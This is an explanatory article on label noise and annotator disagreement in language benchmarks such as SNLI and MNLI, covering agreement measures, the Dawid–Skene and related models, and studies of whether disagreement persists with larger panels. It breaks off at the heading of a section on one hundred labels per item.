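# Annotator error or real ambiguity: what label noise in language benchmarks is, and why it matters for training and evaluation

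## What is a label in a language benchmark, and what does "noise" in it mean?

A benchmark in natural language processing is a collection of texts, called items, each with an answer attached, called a label. Researchers use benchmarks to train language models and to compare them. The people who supply the labels are called annotators. They are sometimes linguists or other experts, but more often crowd workers who do small paid tasks online. Annotators often give the same item different labels, but most benchmarks keep only one label per item. Researchers have long called departures from the correct label "label noise". The term suggests that each item has one true answer and that any other label is an error. This is true of some items, but on others two careful readers can give different answers without either making a mistake.

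The gold label is the one label that a benchmark keeps for each item. The survey *Learning from Disagreement* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to choose it. A single expert may label everything, or two or three experts may label each item and then settle their differences. A crowd may also vote, and the majority's choice usually becomes the gold label. A model's accuracy is the share of items on which its answer matches the gold label, so a model that matches it on 870 of 1,000 test items scores 87 per cent. An answer that two of five annotators chose, when the other three chose the gold label, is scored as wrong, just like an answer that none of them chose.

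In natural language inference (NLI), an annotator reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and judges whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI). In one easy item from SNLI, the premise is "A soccer game with multiple males playing" and the hypothesis is "Some men are playing a sport", and all five annotators chose entailment.

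A harder example appears in *VARIERR NLI* (2024), by Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues. In the premise, somebody steps across a threshold and Tommy "brought the picture down with terrific force on his head". The hypothesis is "Tommy hurt his head bringing the picture down." Three of the four annotators chose entailment, and the fourth chose contradiction. Annotators could give more than one label, and one of the three also chose neutral, explaining that Tommy might have hurt himself or another man. The right label depends mostly on whom "his" refers to. If the head is Tommy's, entailment is reasonable. If it belongs to the person in the doorway, the premise leaves open whether Tommy hurt his own head, so neutral is better. Contradiction is hard to defend on either reading, and the annotator who chose it rejected it on a second look at least a month later.

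In sentiment analysis, the other main task, the annotator decides whether a text, here a tweet, expresses a positive feeling, a negative one or none. Kenyon-Dean, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Sentiment Analysis*, collected five labels for each tweet in a dataset built at McGill University. "Members came in today for lunch to learn more about competitive events" drew five votes for objective, their label for a tweet without sentiment. "i am really missing the food my family makes rn" (right now) drew two positive votes, two negative and one objective. Missing something is unpleasant, but people miss what they love, and a positive or negative label records only one of those feelings. The annotators could also choose "complicated" for mixed or ambiguous tweets, but none of the five did so here.

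### From five votes to one gold label

To build SNLI, Bowman and colleagues showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph, without the photograph, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the scene, one that might be true and one definitely false. Each new caption formed a pair with the original, and the pair's first label was the one the writer intended. For about a tenth of the 570,152 pairs, four more annotators then added their own labels. A label given by at least three of the five people became the gold label. About 2 per cent of these pairs had no such majority, so Bowman and colleagues marked them with a dash in place of a gold label and left them out of training and evaluation.

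Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, followed nearly the same procedure for MNLI, a corpus of 433,000 pairs whose premises come from ten genres, including telephone conversations, travel guides and fiction. All five labels agreed on 58.3 per cent of the validated pairs in SNLI and 58.2 per cent in MNLI, and individual labels matched the gold label 89.0 and 88.7 per cent of the time, respectively. In both corpora, about four in ten validated pairs therefore had at least one dissenting label, which the gold label does not record.

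Annotators never voted on most of the training data, so the label there is the one the writer of the hypothesis intended. In the validated part, the majority overruled the writer on 6.8 per cent of SNLI pairs and 5.6 per cent of MNLI pairs, and the unvalidated pairs probably contain a similar share of labels that a majority would reject.

Both teams took steps against carelessness. Bowman and colleagues found random guessing in an early batch of validation work, deleted it, and from then on used only about 30 trusted workers. Williams and colleagues labelled one per cent of the validation items themselves and paid workers a dollar each time their label matched. This was a sensible way to keep workers attentive, but it also rewarded them for guessing what the researchers would say, and may have suppressed some honest disagreement along with the random guessing.

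The gold label also depends on the voting rule. If three of five annotators must agree, the tweet about family food has no gold label and drops out of the benchmark. The organisers of SemEval 2017, a sentiment analysis competition, used a five-point scale and averaged the votes when there was no majority. Kenyon-Dean and colleagues point out that under this rule, a tweet with two strongly negative votes, two strongly positive votes and one neutral vote gets the gold label "neutral", which only one of the five annotators chose.

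### Error, ambiguity and variation

Disagreement means only that annotators gave an item different labels. An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as a slip of the hand, a lapse of attention or a misread instruction. Ambiguity is a property of an item or a task that makes more than one label defensible. Human label variation is the linguist Barbara Plank's term for disagreement in which annotators have valid reasons for their different labels. The Tommy item contains all of these. Its pronoun is ambiguous, the votes for entailment and neutral are human label variation, and the vote for contradiction appears to be an error, since the annotator who cast it retracted it. Whether the item as a whole is "noisy" is therefore too coarse a question.

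Annotators can largely agree on an ambiguous item, or on a label that a strict semanticist would reject, so votes alone don't show whether an item is ambiguous or its label correct. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) examined MNLI items that had each received 100 new labels. In one, the premise states that technological advances generally come in waves, and the hypothesis is "Advances in electronics come in waves." Technological advances need not be electronic, so neutral is defensible, yet 82 annotators chose entailment. In another, the premise gives the share of empty beds at a hospital company, and the hypothesis repeats the figure but adds "said the report". The premise mentions no report, so strictly the hypothesis does not follow, but 97 of the 100 annotators chose entailment.

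### Where disagreement comes from

Jiang and de Marneffe sorted the causes of disagreement by whether they lie in the item, the instructions or the annotator, a scheme that Aroyo and Welty proposed in *Truth Is a Lie* (2015).

In one pair, about what seems to be a stadium, the disagreement comes from the item itself. The speaker complains that the place is not large enough and adds that they squeezed about forty thousand people in. Annotators had to judge whether it follows that "It doesn't hold many people." Three chose entailment and two chose contradiction. "Many" has no fixed threshold, and the premise supports either a low or a high one.

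Instructions cause a different problem, since the sentences themselves may be clear. Suppose the premise is that a boat sank in the Pacific, and the hypothesis is that a boat sank in the Atlantic. If both describe the same event, they contradict each other; if not, the pair is neutral. The instructions must specify which to assume, but Bowman and colleagues observe that either rule causes problems. If annotators don't assume a shared event, hardly any pair of ordinary sentences counts as a contradiction. If they do, a sentence about Ruth Bader Ginsburg being appointed to the Supreme Court contradicts one about someone eating a sandwich for lunch. Bowman and colleagues tied both sentences to a single photographed scene, which they concede greatly reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

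Finally, annotators tend to choose entailment when a hypothesis reuses most of the premise's words. In one example, the premise is that something sounds convincing in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, North Carolina, and the hypothesis is that these townsfolk think it sounds convincing. The premise doesn't specify who is convinced, but 68 of 100 annotators chose entailment.

Jiang and de Marneffe sorted 450 items by cause of disagreement, assigning some to more than one. Of their 508 attributions, 347 concern the meaning of the sentences, 102 the guidelines and 59 the annotators' behaviour. The text itself is therefore the main source of disagreement, but only among contested items, because they drew the sample from pairs on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed. Two linguistically trained people also had to infer afterwards why others might have disagreed,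 and Jiang and de Marneffe acknowledge that it is hard to know what annotators had in mind. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) describes a different scheme that includes changes in the annotator's state of mind over time, so that one person might label the same text differently on another day.

Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, broadly argue that different sources of disagreement call for different remedies. Clearer instructions, they hold, can close a gap in the guidelines but cannot remove an ambiguity in the text. Some of the annotators' habits, such as tolerating a small addition like "said the report", reflect real differences in how people read, while others, such as judging by overlapping words, are more likely errors.

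Aroyo and Welty are less hopeful about instructions. In their experience, more precise guidelines remove disagreement without improving the labels, because they force annotators to make choices they don't believe are right. They cite a 2002 project whose guidelines treated geographical relations as static. Under that rule, a sentence in which Monica Lewinsky "came here to get away from the chaos in" the capital expresses the relation that she is located in the capital. The two positions can be reconciled, because a convention about the boats does no harm when it overrides nobody's reading of either sentence, whereas the Lewinsky ruling overrides what the sentence plainly means. Whether a guideline improves a label or only makes annotators agree on it depends on the case, and Jayaweera and Dorr report that no established method yet separates disagreement due to ambiguity from the other kinds.

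### Measuring disagreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items on which two annotators coincide. It flatters them, because some matches would occur by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two annotators label 100 tweets. Each labels 60 objective, 20 positive and 20 negative, and they agree on 80. If each had assigned labels at random in those same proportions, they would be expected to agree on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.44 of the tweets. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44), or about 0.64. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

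Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Artstein describes a text of some 19,000 words and symbols, about one per cent of which belong to the phenomenon that annotators must find. If two annotators each mark 200 words or symbols with no overlap, they still agree on 98 per cent of the text. The agreement expected by chance at those rates is also about 98 per cent (0.99² + 0.01²), so kappa is roughly zero or slightly below.

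Fleiss's version of kappa handles more than two annotators. For SNLI it is 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and only 0.60 for neutral. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, but it is calculated from disagreements and can treat some as more serious than others. Artstein and Poesio recommend it for many such tasks in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*.

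These coefficients describe a whole dataset. For a single item the usual measure is the entropy of its label distribution, that is, of the shares p of annotators who chose each label:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

An item with unanimous votes has an entropy of 0 bits. A 95/5 split gives 0.29 bits and a 50/50 split gives 1 bit. With three labels the maximum is 1.58 bits, and the tweet about family food, whose five votes split two, two and one, has 1.52 bits.

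Majority vote hides this difference almost completely, because the gold labels in the released benchmark look equally firm whether annotators mostly agreed or were evenly split. Suppose annotators split 95 to 5 on an item. Five picked at random will all choose the majority label about 77% of the time. Now suppose they split 50 to 50 between two labels. Five votes always produce a majority, so this item also gets a gold label, but a new panel of five would reverse it half the time.

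Entropy does not show why annotators disagree. The 5 per cent who disagree may have clicked the wrong button, or they may have noticed something that the other 95 per cent missed. An even split may result from two reasonable readings of the text or from one badly written instruction.

### How opinion moved

For a long time, most researchers treated disagreement among annotators as a nuisance that better averaging could remove. The classic tool is a model that Dawid and Skene published in 1979, which assumes that each item has one true label and estimates it from the annotators' imperfect votes. This works very well where there is a fact to recover. Uma and colleagues report on a task in which annotators decide whether a noun phrase refers to something new or something already mentioned. Majority vote matched the experts' labels on 89.5 per cent of the items, and Dawid and Skene's method on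 98.1 per cent. On part-of-speech tags for tweets, however, the method did slightly worse than majority vote, at 79.1 against 79.7 per cent.

Research on part-of-speech tagging also challenged early on the assumption that each item has a single correct label. *Linguistically debatable or just plain wrong?* (Plank, Hovy and Søgaard, 2014) reports a study in which annotators with degrees in linguistics tagged news text, tweets and transcribed speech, deliberately without guidelines for the hard cases. The annotators kept confusing the same pairs of tags. In "Noam likes social media", for example, "social" can pass for an adjective or for part of a compound noun. The pattern of confusions was similar across the kinds of text, with rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.87, which random slips would not produce.

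A shared misunderstanding could also produce such a pattern, though, so Plank and colleagues asked three annotators with doctorates in linguistics to judge 440 pairs of conflicting tags from news text. They judged only about 20 per cent of the conflicting tags to be errors, which came to less than 2 per cent of all the tags. When nine members of linguistics faculties chose their favourite analyses for ten examples, they disagreed on eight. The three annotators were asked whether each tag was plausible, which is a lenient test. The 20 per cent figure also comes from trained linguists working on word classes, so we can't assume it holds for crowd workers judging inferences or moods.

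A year later, Aroyo and Welty developed the finding into a research programme, writing that disagreement "is not noise but signal". Their evidence came from medical sentences in which annotators named the relation between two terms. When a sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, every annotator chose "treats". When another reported that, with antibiotics in short supply, people had used DDT against the insects that carry typhus, the annotators chose many different relations, which was a good indication that the sentence expresses no clear relation between the two terms. The slogan overstates the argument a little, because Aroyo and Welty also treat some disagreement as noise when they score annotators and mark as low quality anyone who persistently agrees with nobody. They also claim that every example has more than one truth, which is hard to reconcile with the unanimous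 labels on the antibiotics sentence.

By 2022, neighbouring fields had a dozen names for the idea that annotators can plausibly label the same item differently. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed "human label variation" to cover them all. She preferred "variation" to "disagreement" because she felt that "disagreement" implies the views involved cannot all hold. Her definition includes only plausible differences and excludes errors such as attention slips. Someone must therefore decide which differences are plausible, a task that the older view did not require and that Plank called important and largely overlooked.

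In the validated part of SNLI, which has about 57,000 pairs with five labels each, 11 per cent of individual labels, or some 31,000, differ from the gold label. If they are slips, it makes sense to correct or discard them. Where slips have also decided the gold label, it makes sense to change that too, because a model trained on it learns something false and a model tested against it is marked wrong for a correct answer. If the differing labels record legitimate second readings, correcting or discarding them would destroy accurate information about how people understand the sentences. The Tommy item needs both treatments, with contradiction removed and entailment and neutral kept.

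## How could anyone tell a mistake from a legitimate second reading?

In one MNLI item, the premise is "It's absurd but I can't help it. Sir James nodded again" and the hypothesis is "Sir James thinks it's absurd." The first five annotators split three to two between entailment and neutral. Of the 100 later labels that Jiang and de Marneffe report, 63 were entailment, 35 neutral and 2 contradiction. A nod usually means agreement, though it can also mean "go on".

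Ignoring contradiction, the split is roughly 60/40 between entailment and neutral, and at least three explanations fit. First, the item may have one true label, and the annotators who chose the other were careless. They could be the majority, since neutral is correct on a strict reading. Second, the annotators may belong to two groups, one that always takes a nod as agreement and one that always wants the agreement spelled out. Third, each annotator may be unsure, and would choose entailment six times out of ten and neutral the other four.

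With only one vote per person on this one item, no statistical method can distinguish between the three explanations, because any given vote count has the same probability under all of them. In each case, a randomly chosen person has a 60 per cent chance of choosing entailment, and one person's vote doesn't affect another's. The chance of getting exactly 60 entailment votes out of 100 is therefore about 8 per cent under all three.

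The two votes for contradiction, the third label, help a little in telling carelessness from ambiguity. Annotators who clicked at random would choose each of the three labels equally often, so two votes for contradiction suggest about six random clicks in all. Carelessness could still explain the split, but only if most of the careless annotators made the same mistake.

Real items can also mix the three. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people with experience of annotation projects, and identified five sources of problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity.

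### What each explanation predicts

Further evidence can separate the explanations, at least in part. For the 60/40 item, they predict roughly the following:

| Further evidence | Careless annotators | Two camps | Unsure individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| More annotators of the same kind | Still 60/40 | Still 60/40 | Still 60/40 |
| The same annotators, asked again | Many switch if they had lapses; few switch if they misunderstood the task | Nobody switches | Many switch |
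| Votes on many other items | Some people dissent often | The same people side together on similar items | No lasting sides |
| Written reasons | Weak or irrelevant on one side | Sound on both sides | Often mention both readings |
| Expert review | Experts settle on one label | Experts split, or accept both | Experts hesitate, or accept both |
| Clearer instructions or better pay | The split shrinks | The split stays, unless a rule imposes one reading | The split stays, unless a rule imposes one reading |

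Adding annotators settles whether a split is an accident of a small panel. The pair with the added words "said the report" also began at three votes to two, and ended at 97 to 3. Another pair with the same start, in which both sentences are questions, ended with 45 votes for entailment and 52 for neutral, so the majority label changed from entailment to neutral. The standard error of a 60 per cent share is about 22 percentage points with five votes and 5 points with 100. After that, extra votes only make the estimate of the split more precise. Richer answers can add information. Jiang and de Marneffe cite Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who collected judgements on a continuous scale and tested whether they formed more than one cluster.

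Asking the same people again is more informative. If the split comes from two groups with stable views, everyone repeats their first answer. If everyone is equally unsure, each person gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52, which is also how often two different people agree.

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, ran this test on four tasks. They took 50 items from each task, all ones on which the original annotators had disagreed, and had the same 16 crowd workers label every item twice, two weeks apart. On the NLI items, individuals repeated their own label 72.6 per cent of the time, while two different people agreed 58.6 per cent of the time. On tweet sentiment the figures were 69.2 and 63.6 per cent. If annotators simply fell into camps with fixed readings, self-agreement would be near 100 per cent, and if they were only uncertain,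 the two figures would be equal, so neither explanation is enough. Annotators seem to differ from one another in lasting ways, more on inference than on sentiment, but also to be quite inconsistent in their own labels. The sample is small, and people who remembered their first answers would have inflated the self-agreement. A few bad workers can't account for the inconsistency, because every annotator's self-agreement across the four tasks was between 67.5 and 81.5 per cent.

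This test measures whether a label is stable, but a stable label can still be wrong. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with offensive language. Two people may have different but steady views on whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. Two others may both hold that sarcasm is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it. Both pairs would disagree in the same way every time, but only the second disagreement involves an error by the annotators' own standards. The paper's framework has separate terms for these two cases, for the difficulty of the item, and for passing states such as fatigue, and the paper estimates how much some of these contribute in real NLI data. A changed answer is just as hard to interpret, because it can result from either a lapse of attention or an honest toss-up.

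People also learn between rounds. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), annotators who labelled texts for social influence repeated some of them after the main work, and agreed only weakly with their own earlier labels (a mean alpha of 0.44). Perfect agreement, though, would have meant that they had learned nothing in between. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) had three annotators score texts for subjectivity, and no two of them correlated above 0.24 on a subset of 250. When two of them scored the subset again, their new scores correlated at 0.68 with each other, more than either annotator's did with their own first scores. Random slips wouldn't make two people agree more. They may have read better the second time, or they may have settled into a common habit.

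An annotator's habits are easier to see over many items. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports that, of the four annotators who labelled the Tommy item and 499 others, one chose neutral most often and another chose contradiction most often. Pairs of them agreed with a kappa of only 0.31 to 0.41. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a new annotator found stigma in 66.7 per cent of items, while two experienced colleagues found it in 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. The newcomer probably had a lower threshold for stigma, but the percentages don't show whether that threshold was a defensible view or a misunderstanding of the task.

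Written reasons are more direct evidence, because they can show which reading led an annotator to a label. They can also show that annotators disagree less than their labels suggest. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues compared explanations in two NLI datasets and found annotators who chose different labels but gave highly similar explanations. Two people might both write that Sir James's nod probably signals agreement, but differ on whether "probably" is enough for entailment. However, an annotator can choose a label first and think of a reason afterwards, and someone still has to judge whether the reason is good. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had the annotators do this by later reviewing their own reasons and one another's.

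Experts more often do the judging, but relying on them means assuming that their reading is the right one. Harvey and colleagues call expert labels a proxy for the truth, which may itself be unknown or contested. Uma and colleagues describe a photograph with the gold label "street" that every annotator labelled "inside city", and they consider the annotators' answer acceptable. Experts also disagree about which items are ambiguous. Abercrombie and colleagues asked two postdoctoral researchers to sort the study's items into straightforward, subjective and ambiguous ones. The researchers' agreement (kappa) was 0.47 on inference and 0.11 on sentiment. Even after they settled their differences, their categories did not match the pattern of answers that annotators repeated or changed.

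Even a single expert may label the same text differently at different times. *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026) describes an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels she had devised, such as "contact" or "disruption". She did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Agreement between the labels from the three rounds was low, with a kappa of 0.17 to 0.29. Because this was one person doing an unusually open-ended task, the figures are weak evidence about NLI, but they show that expertise doesn't guarantee a consistent reading.

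Better instructions and pay should reduce carelessness, so disagreement that remains after improving them is some evidence for one of the other explanations. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited workers with perfect approval records and paid them above the local living wage, but the workers still changed about a quarter of their answers. The annotators who gave the 100 labels for Sir James had passed several rounds of screening and training. Uma and colleagues note that increasingly detailed guidelines for part-of-speech tagging did not eliminate the hard cases.

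A split that disappears is harder to interpret, because the new rule may have excluded a legitimate reading, as in the Lewinsky example. Agreement alone is weak evidence that labels are correct. Passonneau and Carpenter point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that two annotators who always give the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question agree perfectly. In one project they describe, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, and so agreed on the omissions.

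### The Dawid–Skene model

The Dawid–Skene model comes from medicine, where several doctors might take the same patient's history and nobody has the correct answers to check them against. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates without those answers.

Their model gives every item one hidden true label. Each label k has a prevalence π(k), the share of items for which it is true. Each annotator j has an error table, in which the entry θⱼ(k, l) is the probability that j answers l when the true label is k. A good annotator's table has high probabilities where k = l. The model also assumes that annotators answer independently once the true label is fixed.

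At the start nobody knows the true labels or the error tables, but either would be enough to estimate the other. The procedure therefore begins with a rough guess at the true labels, such as each item's vote shares, and alternates between two steps. In one, it treats the current guesses as correct and counts how often each annotator gave each answer, which yields the error tables and the prevalences. In the other, it uses those numbers to revise the probability of each possible true label:

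P(truth is k, given the votes) ∝ π(k) × θ₁(k, vote 1) × θ₂(k, vote 2) × θ₃(k, vote 3)

The steps repeat until the numbers settle. Passonneau and Carpenter work through the second step for an item with two possible labels and three annotators, here called A, B and C:

| | If the truth is label 1 | If the truth is label 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| A votes for label 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
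| B votes for label 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| C votes for label 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.00975 | 0.0768 |
| Share of the total | 0.11 | 0.89 |

Label 1 wins the vote two to one, but label 2 is far more probable, partly because it is more common. If the labels were equally common, label 2 would still have a probability of 0.66, because C rarely answers 2 when the truth is 1, while A and B often answer 1 when the truth is 2. When the procedure next updates the error tables, it counts this item as 0.11 of a label-1 item and 0.89 of a label-2 item, so it records most of A's vote as a mistake.

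That is sensible if A was mistaken. But the 0.89 is the probability that label 2 is the one true label, and the model cannot represent the possibility that both labels are right. All of its evidence comes from comparing annotators with one another. *End-to-End Annotator Bias Approximation on Crowdsourced Single-Label Sentiment Analysis* (2021) points out that if each item was labeled only once, the procedure returns that label.

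The model can give one label of the 60/40 item an unjustifiably high probability. Suppose that both labels are equally common and that every annotator is right 60 per cent of the time. Each vote for entailment then multiplies the odds of entailment by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote for neutral divides them by 1.5. With 60 votes for entailment and 40 for neutral, the odds are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300 to 1. The model would put the probability of entailment above 99.9 per cent, even if 40 per cent of people had a sound and lasting preference for neutral.

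Something similar happens with real data. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, applied the model to two datasets in which annotators had judged content safe or unsafe. The model gave one answer a probability above 99 per cent on 92 per cent of the items in one dataset and 98 per cent in the other. It estimated that annotators recognised truly safe items only 50 to 61 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Kohli interprets this as legitimate disagreement that the model counted as incompetence. That may be right, but as Kohli acknowledges, the comparison shows only that the model's labels differ from the raw vote shares, not that the vote shares are closer to the truth.

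The independence assumption can also bias the model's estimates of annotators' error rates. Torrance (1994) studied related models for medical tests and found that when some observers share their errors, the models usually underestimate those observers' error rates and overestimate those of an observer who works independently. Members of a camp are dependent in this way, because their votes are correlated for a reason that the supposed true label doesn't capture. The model's confidence in a label is therefore not evidence that the item has only one true label.

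### Why difficulty is not ambiguity

An obvious improvement is to let items differ in difficulty. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, did this with a model called GLAD, in which the probability that an annotator labels an item correctly is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ))

Here α is the annotator's ability, and β is a positive number that is larger for easier items. An annotator with α = 1 is right 98 per cent of the time on an item with β = 4, but only 52 per cent on one with β = 0.1. In a simulation with easy and hard images, GLAD got 4.5 per cent of the labels wrong, against 8.4 per cent for Dawid and Skene's method and 11.2 per cent for majority vote.

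The hard item still has a correct answer, and an annotator with α = 30 would find it 95 per cent of the time. Whitehill and colleagues call an item at the extreme of difficulty "very ambiguous", meaning that even the best annotator has only a 50 per cent chance of labelling it correctly. Assuming a correct answer suits one of their tests, in which annotators judged from photographs of smiles whether a muscle around the eyes was active. Each photograph had a correct answer, even if the muscle was hard to see. But a more able reader of the tweet about missing family food would probably see both feelings more clearly and find it no easier to choose one.

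A model can represent two legitimate answers only if it allows an item to have more than one true label. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) allows one for each group of annotators. In a simulation, 150 annotators labelled 500 items, with some random answers mixed in. Four-fifths of the annotators belonged to a majority group and the rest to a minority. As the groups differed on more items, the Dawid–Skene model and four other standard methods recovered the minority's labels less often, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG also estimated each annotator's reliability better. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that allows only one true label per item.

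The simulation was favourable to NUTMEG because the simulated annotators came in two groups, each with one true label. On real data, researchers must tell the model who belongs to which group, and nobody knows in advance whether people who take a nod as agreement share an age, a region or anything else. Within a group, NUTMEG still treats every departure from the group's label as "spam", so an annotator who is honestly unsure about Sir James would count as a spammer or as reliable depending on which label they chose that day.

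## Does disagreement about inference persist when more people are asked?

Most NLI items that split a small panel stay contested when many more people are asked, though on some of them one label moves far ahead. Two groups of researchers tested this by collecting more judgments on the same items. One group asked 50 people per item to answer on a sliding scale, and the other asked 100 people per item to choose among the three standard labels. If dissenting labels were mostly slips, a larger panel would leave one label far ahead on almost every item.

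### Fifty people and a slider

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, took 100 pairs from each of five datasets: SNLI, MNLI, RTE2, JOCI and DNC. RTE2 consists mostly of news text, with labels from experts. JOCI tests common-sense inferences, and most of DNC's hypotheses come from templates that test specific points of language. Because the datasets were so varied, a quirk of one was unlikely to explain the result.

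Fifty crowd workers rated each pair by moving a slider to show how likely the hypothesis was if the premise was true. The slider ran from definitely false on the left to definitely true on the right, and the middle meant that the premise left the question open. The scale ran from −50 to 50, but the workers did not see the numbers. They could also tick a box to report that a sentence made no sense.

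Pavlick and Kwiatkowski then removed 14 of the 509 workers because their ratings correlated unusually poorly with other people's, and 37 because they had given fewer than 15 usable ratings. They also dropped the four pairs with fewer than 15 ratings left, leaving 496 of the 500 pairs with a mean of 39 ratings each. The first filter is a sensible defence against random clicking, but it may also remove a few careful readers with unusual interpretations, so if anything it makes the remaining workers look more united. Because some people use the whole slider and others stay near the middle, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also rescaled each worker's ratings to have the same average and spread within each batch of 20 pairs.

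They reasoned that if a pair has one true position on the scale, and people miss it by random amounts, the ratings should form a single bell curve (a Gaussian). A difficult pair would have a wider curve, but still only one. If people hold different readings, a mixture of several curves should fit better:

p(x) = w₁N(x; μ₁, σ₁) + w₂N(x; μ₂, σ₂) + …

Here N is a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, and each weight w is the share of ratings that belong to that curve.

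A mixture can usually fit the ratings it is fitted to better than a single curve can, because it has more numbers to adjust. To avoid rewarding this, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside 10 ratings per pair, fitted both models to the rest (29 on average), and compared how probable each model made those 10. The mixture could use just one curve if one was enough.

For most pairs, one curve was enough to describe the ratings. Where the two models differed, the mixture usually predicted the unseen ratings better, so the extra curves were not just fitting noise in the sample. About 20 per cent of the pairs had a second curve with a weight above 0.2, and few had a sizeable third. In one of these pairs, people disagreed about whether swatting something is necessarily forceful, and in another, about whether something must be true because somebody confessed to it.

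### What a second curve proves

The test assumes that noise forms a single bell curve, but mistakes need not take that shape. Suppose four in five workers read a pair carefully and put the slider near the same point, while the fifth drags it to a random place. The ratings then form a narrow peak on top of a low, broad spread. Two curves fit this better than one, even though the careful workers all interpret the pair the same way. Setting some ratings aside to check the fit does not help, because careless workers supply some of those too.

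The ends of the slider cause a similar problem. Suppose everyone thinks a hypothesis is almost certainly true, and their private judgements follow a bell curve centred on 45 with a standard deviation of 20. The slider stops at 50, so about 40 per cent of the workers give a rating of exactly 50, and the other ratings spread out below it. A narrow curve at 50 and a wide one beside it will fit these ratings better than a single curve. Rescaling blurs the pile-up, because the end of the slider then has a different value for different workers, but it does not make the ratings symmetrical.

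This probably does not account for all of the 20 per cent. Because Pavlick and Kwiatkowski balanced their sample across the labels, many pairs must have been clear entailments or contradictions, with ratings near one end of the slider. If the ends routinely produced a large second curve, more pairs should have had one. Their published examples also have two distinct peaks, not one peak with a tail.

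The test can also miss real differences. If two groups are equally large and have the same spread, their combined ratings form a single peak unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. People who take a nod as strong evidence of agreement and people who take it as weak evidence could easily look like one uncertain group. The 20 per cent is therefore a rough estimate of the share of pairs on which people form clearly separate clusters. The share of ambiguous pairs could be higher or lower.

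Whether both clusters are right depends on what entailment means. In formal logic, a premise entails a hypothesis only if the hypothesis is true in every situation in which the premise is true. On that definition, one of the two groups that disagree about "swat" may be wrong about the word. NLI researchers have mostly used a looser definition from 2006, which requires only that a typical reader would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski adopted this definition and deliberately gave their workers little instruction. If the goal is to predict what ordinary people infer, a large and stable minority cannot be dismissed as wrong, but this follows from the choice of goal, not from the distribution of the ratings.

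### Whether context settles the matter

People might disagree because they see the sentences without their surrounding text and fill in the missing details differently. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski tested this with sentences from Wikipedia. They made each hypothesis by replacing one word with a related word, such as an antonym or a more general term. Some workers judged only the original word and its replacement, some judged both sentences, and some judged the new sentence after reading the whole original paragraph.

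Disagreement rose with context, with the variance of the ratings increasing from 0.34 for words to 0.41 for sentences and 0.56 for paragraphs. The mixture predicted unseen ratings better than the single curve did, and its gain in log likelihood rose from 0.11 for words to 0.21 for sentences and 0.22 for paragraphs, although the last two figures do not differ significantly. In one example, workers mostly agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, they split into a larger group near contradiction and a smaller one near neutral.

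Pavlick and Kwiatkowski suggest that people share default meanings for isolated words, and that a paragraph gives them more to interpret. They acknowledge that a paragraph is also more tiring to read, but argue that tiredness would increase the variance without producing separate clusters. They therefore trust the mixture model's better fit more than the variance. This defence is weakened by the fact that two curves would also fit better than one if some readers were careful and others careless. The experiment is still good evidence that a little more context would not make the disagreement disappear.

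Pavlick and Kwiatkowski also asked whether a model's uncertainty already reflects human disagreement, meaning that the probability an NLI model assigns to each label matches the share of people who choose it. They trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on each dataset and converted the slider ratings into labels. They compared BERT's probabilities with people's labels only on the 289 pairs for which the original label, the new majority label and BERT's most probable label were the same. Even on these pairs, BERT's probabilities poorly predicted how people had split. Its confidence depended more on the dataset than on the pair. It nearly always divided its probability among several labels on RTE2 and typically put almost all of it on one label on SNLI.

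### One hundred labels per item

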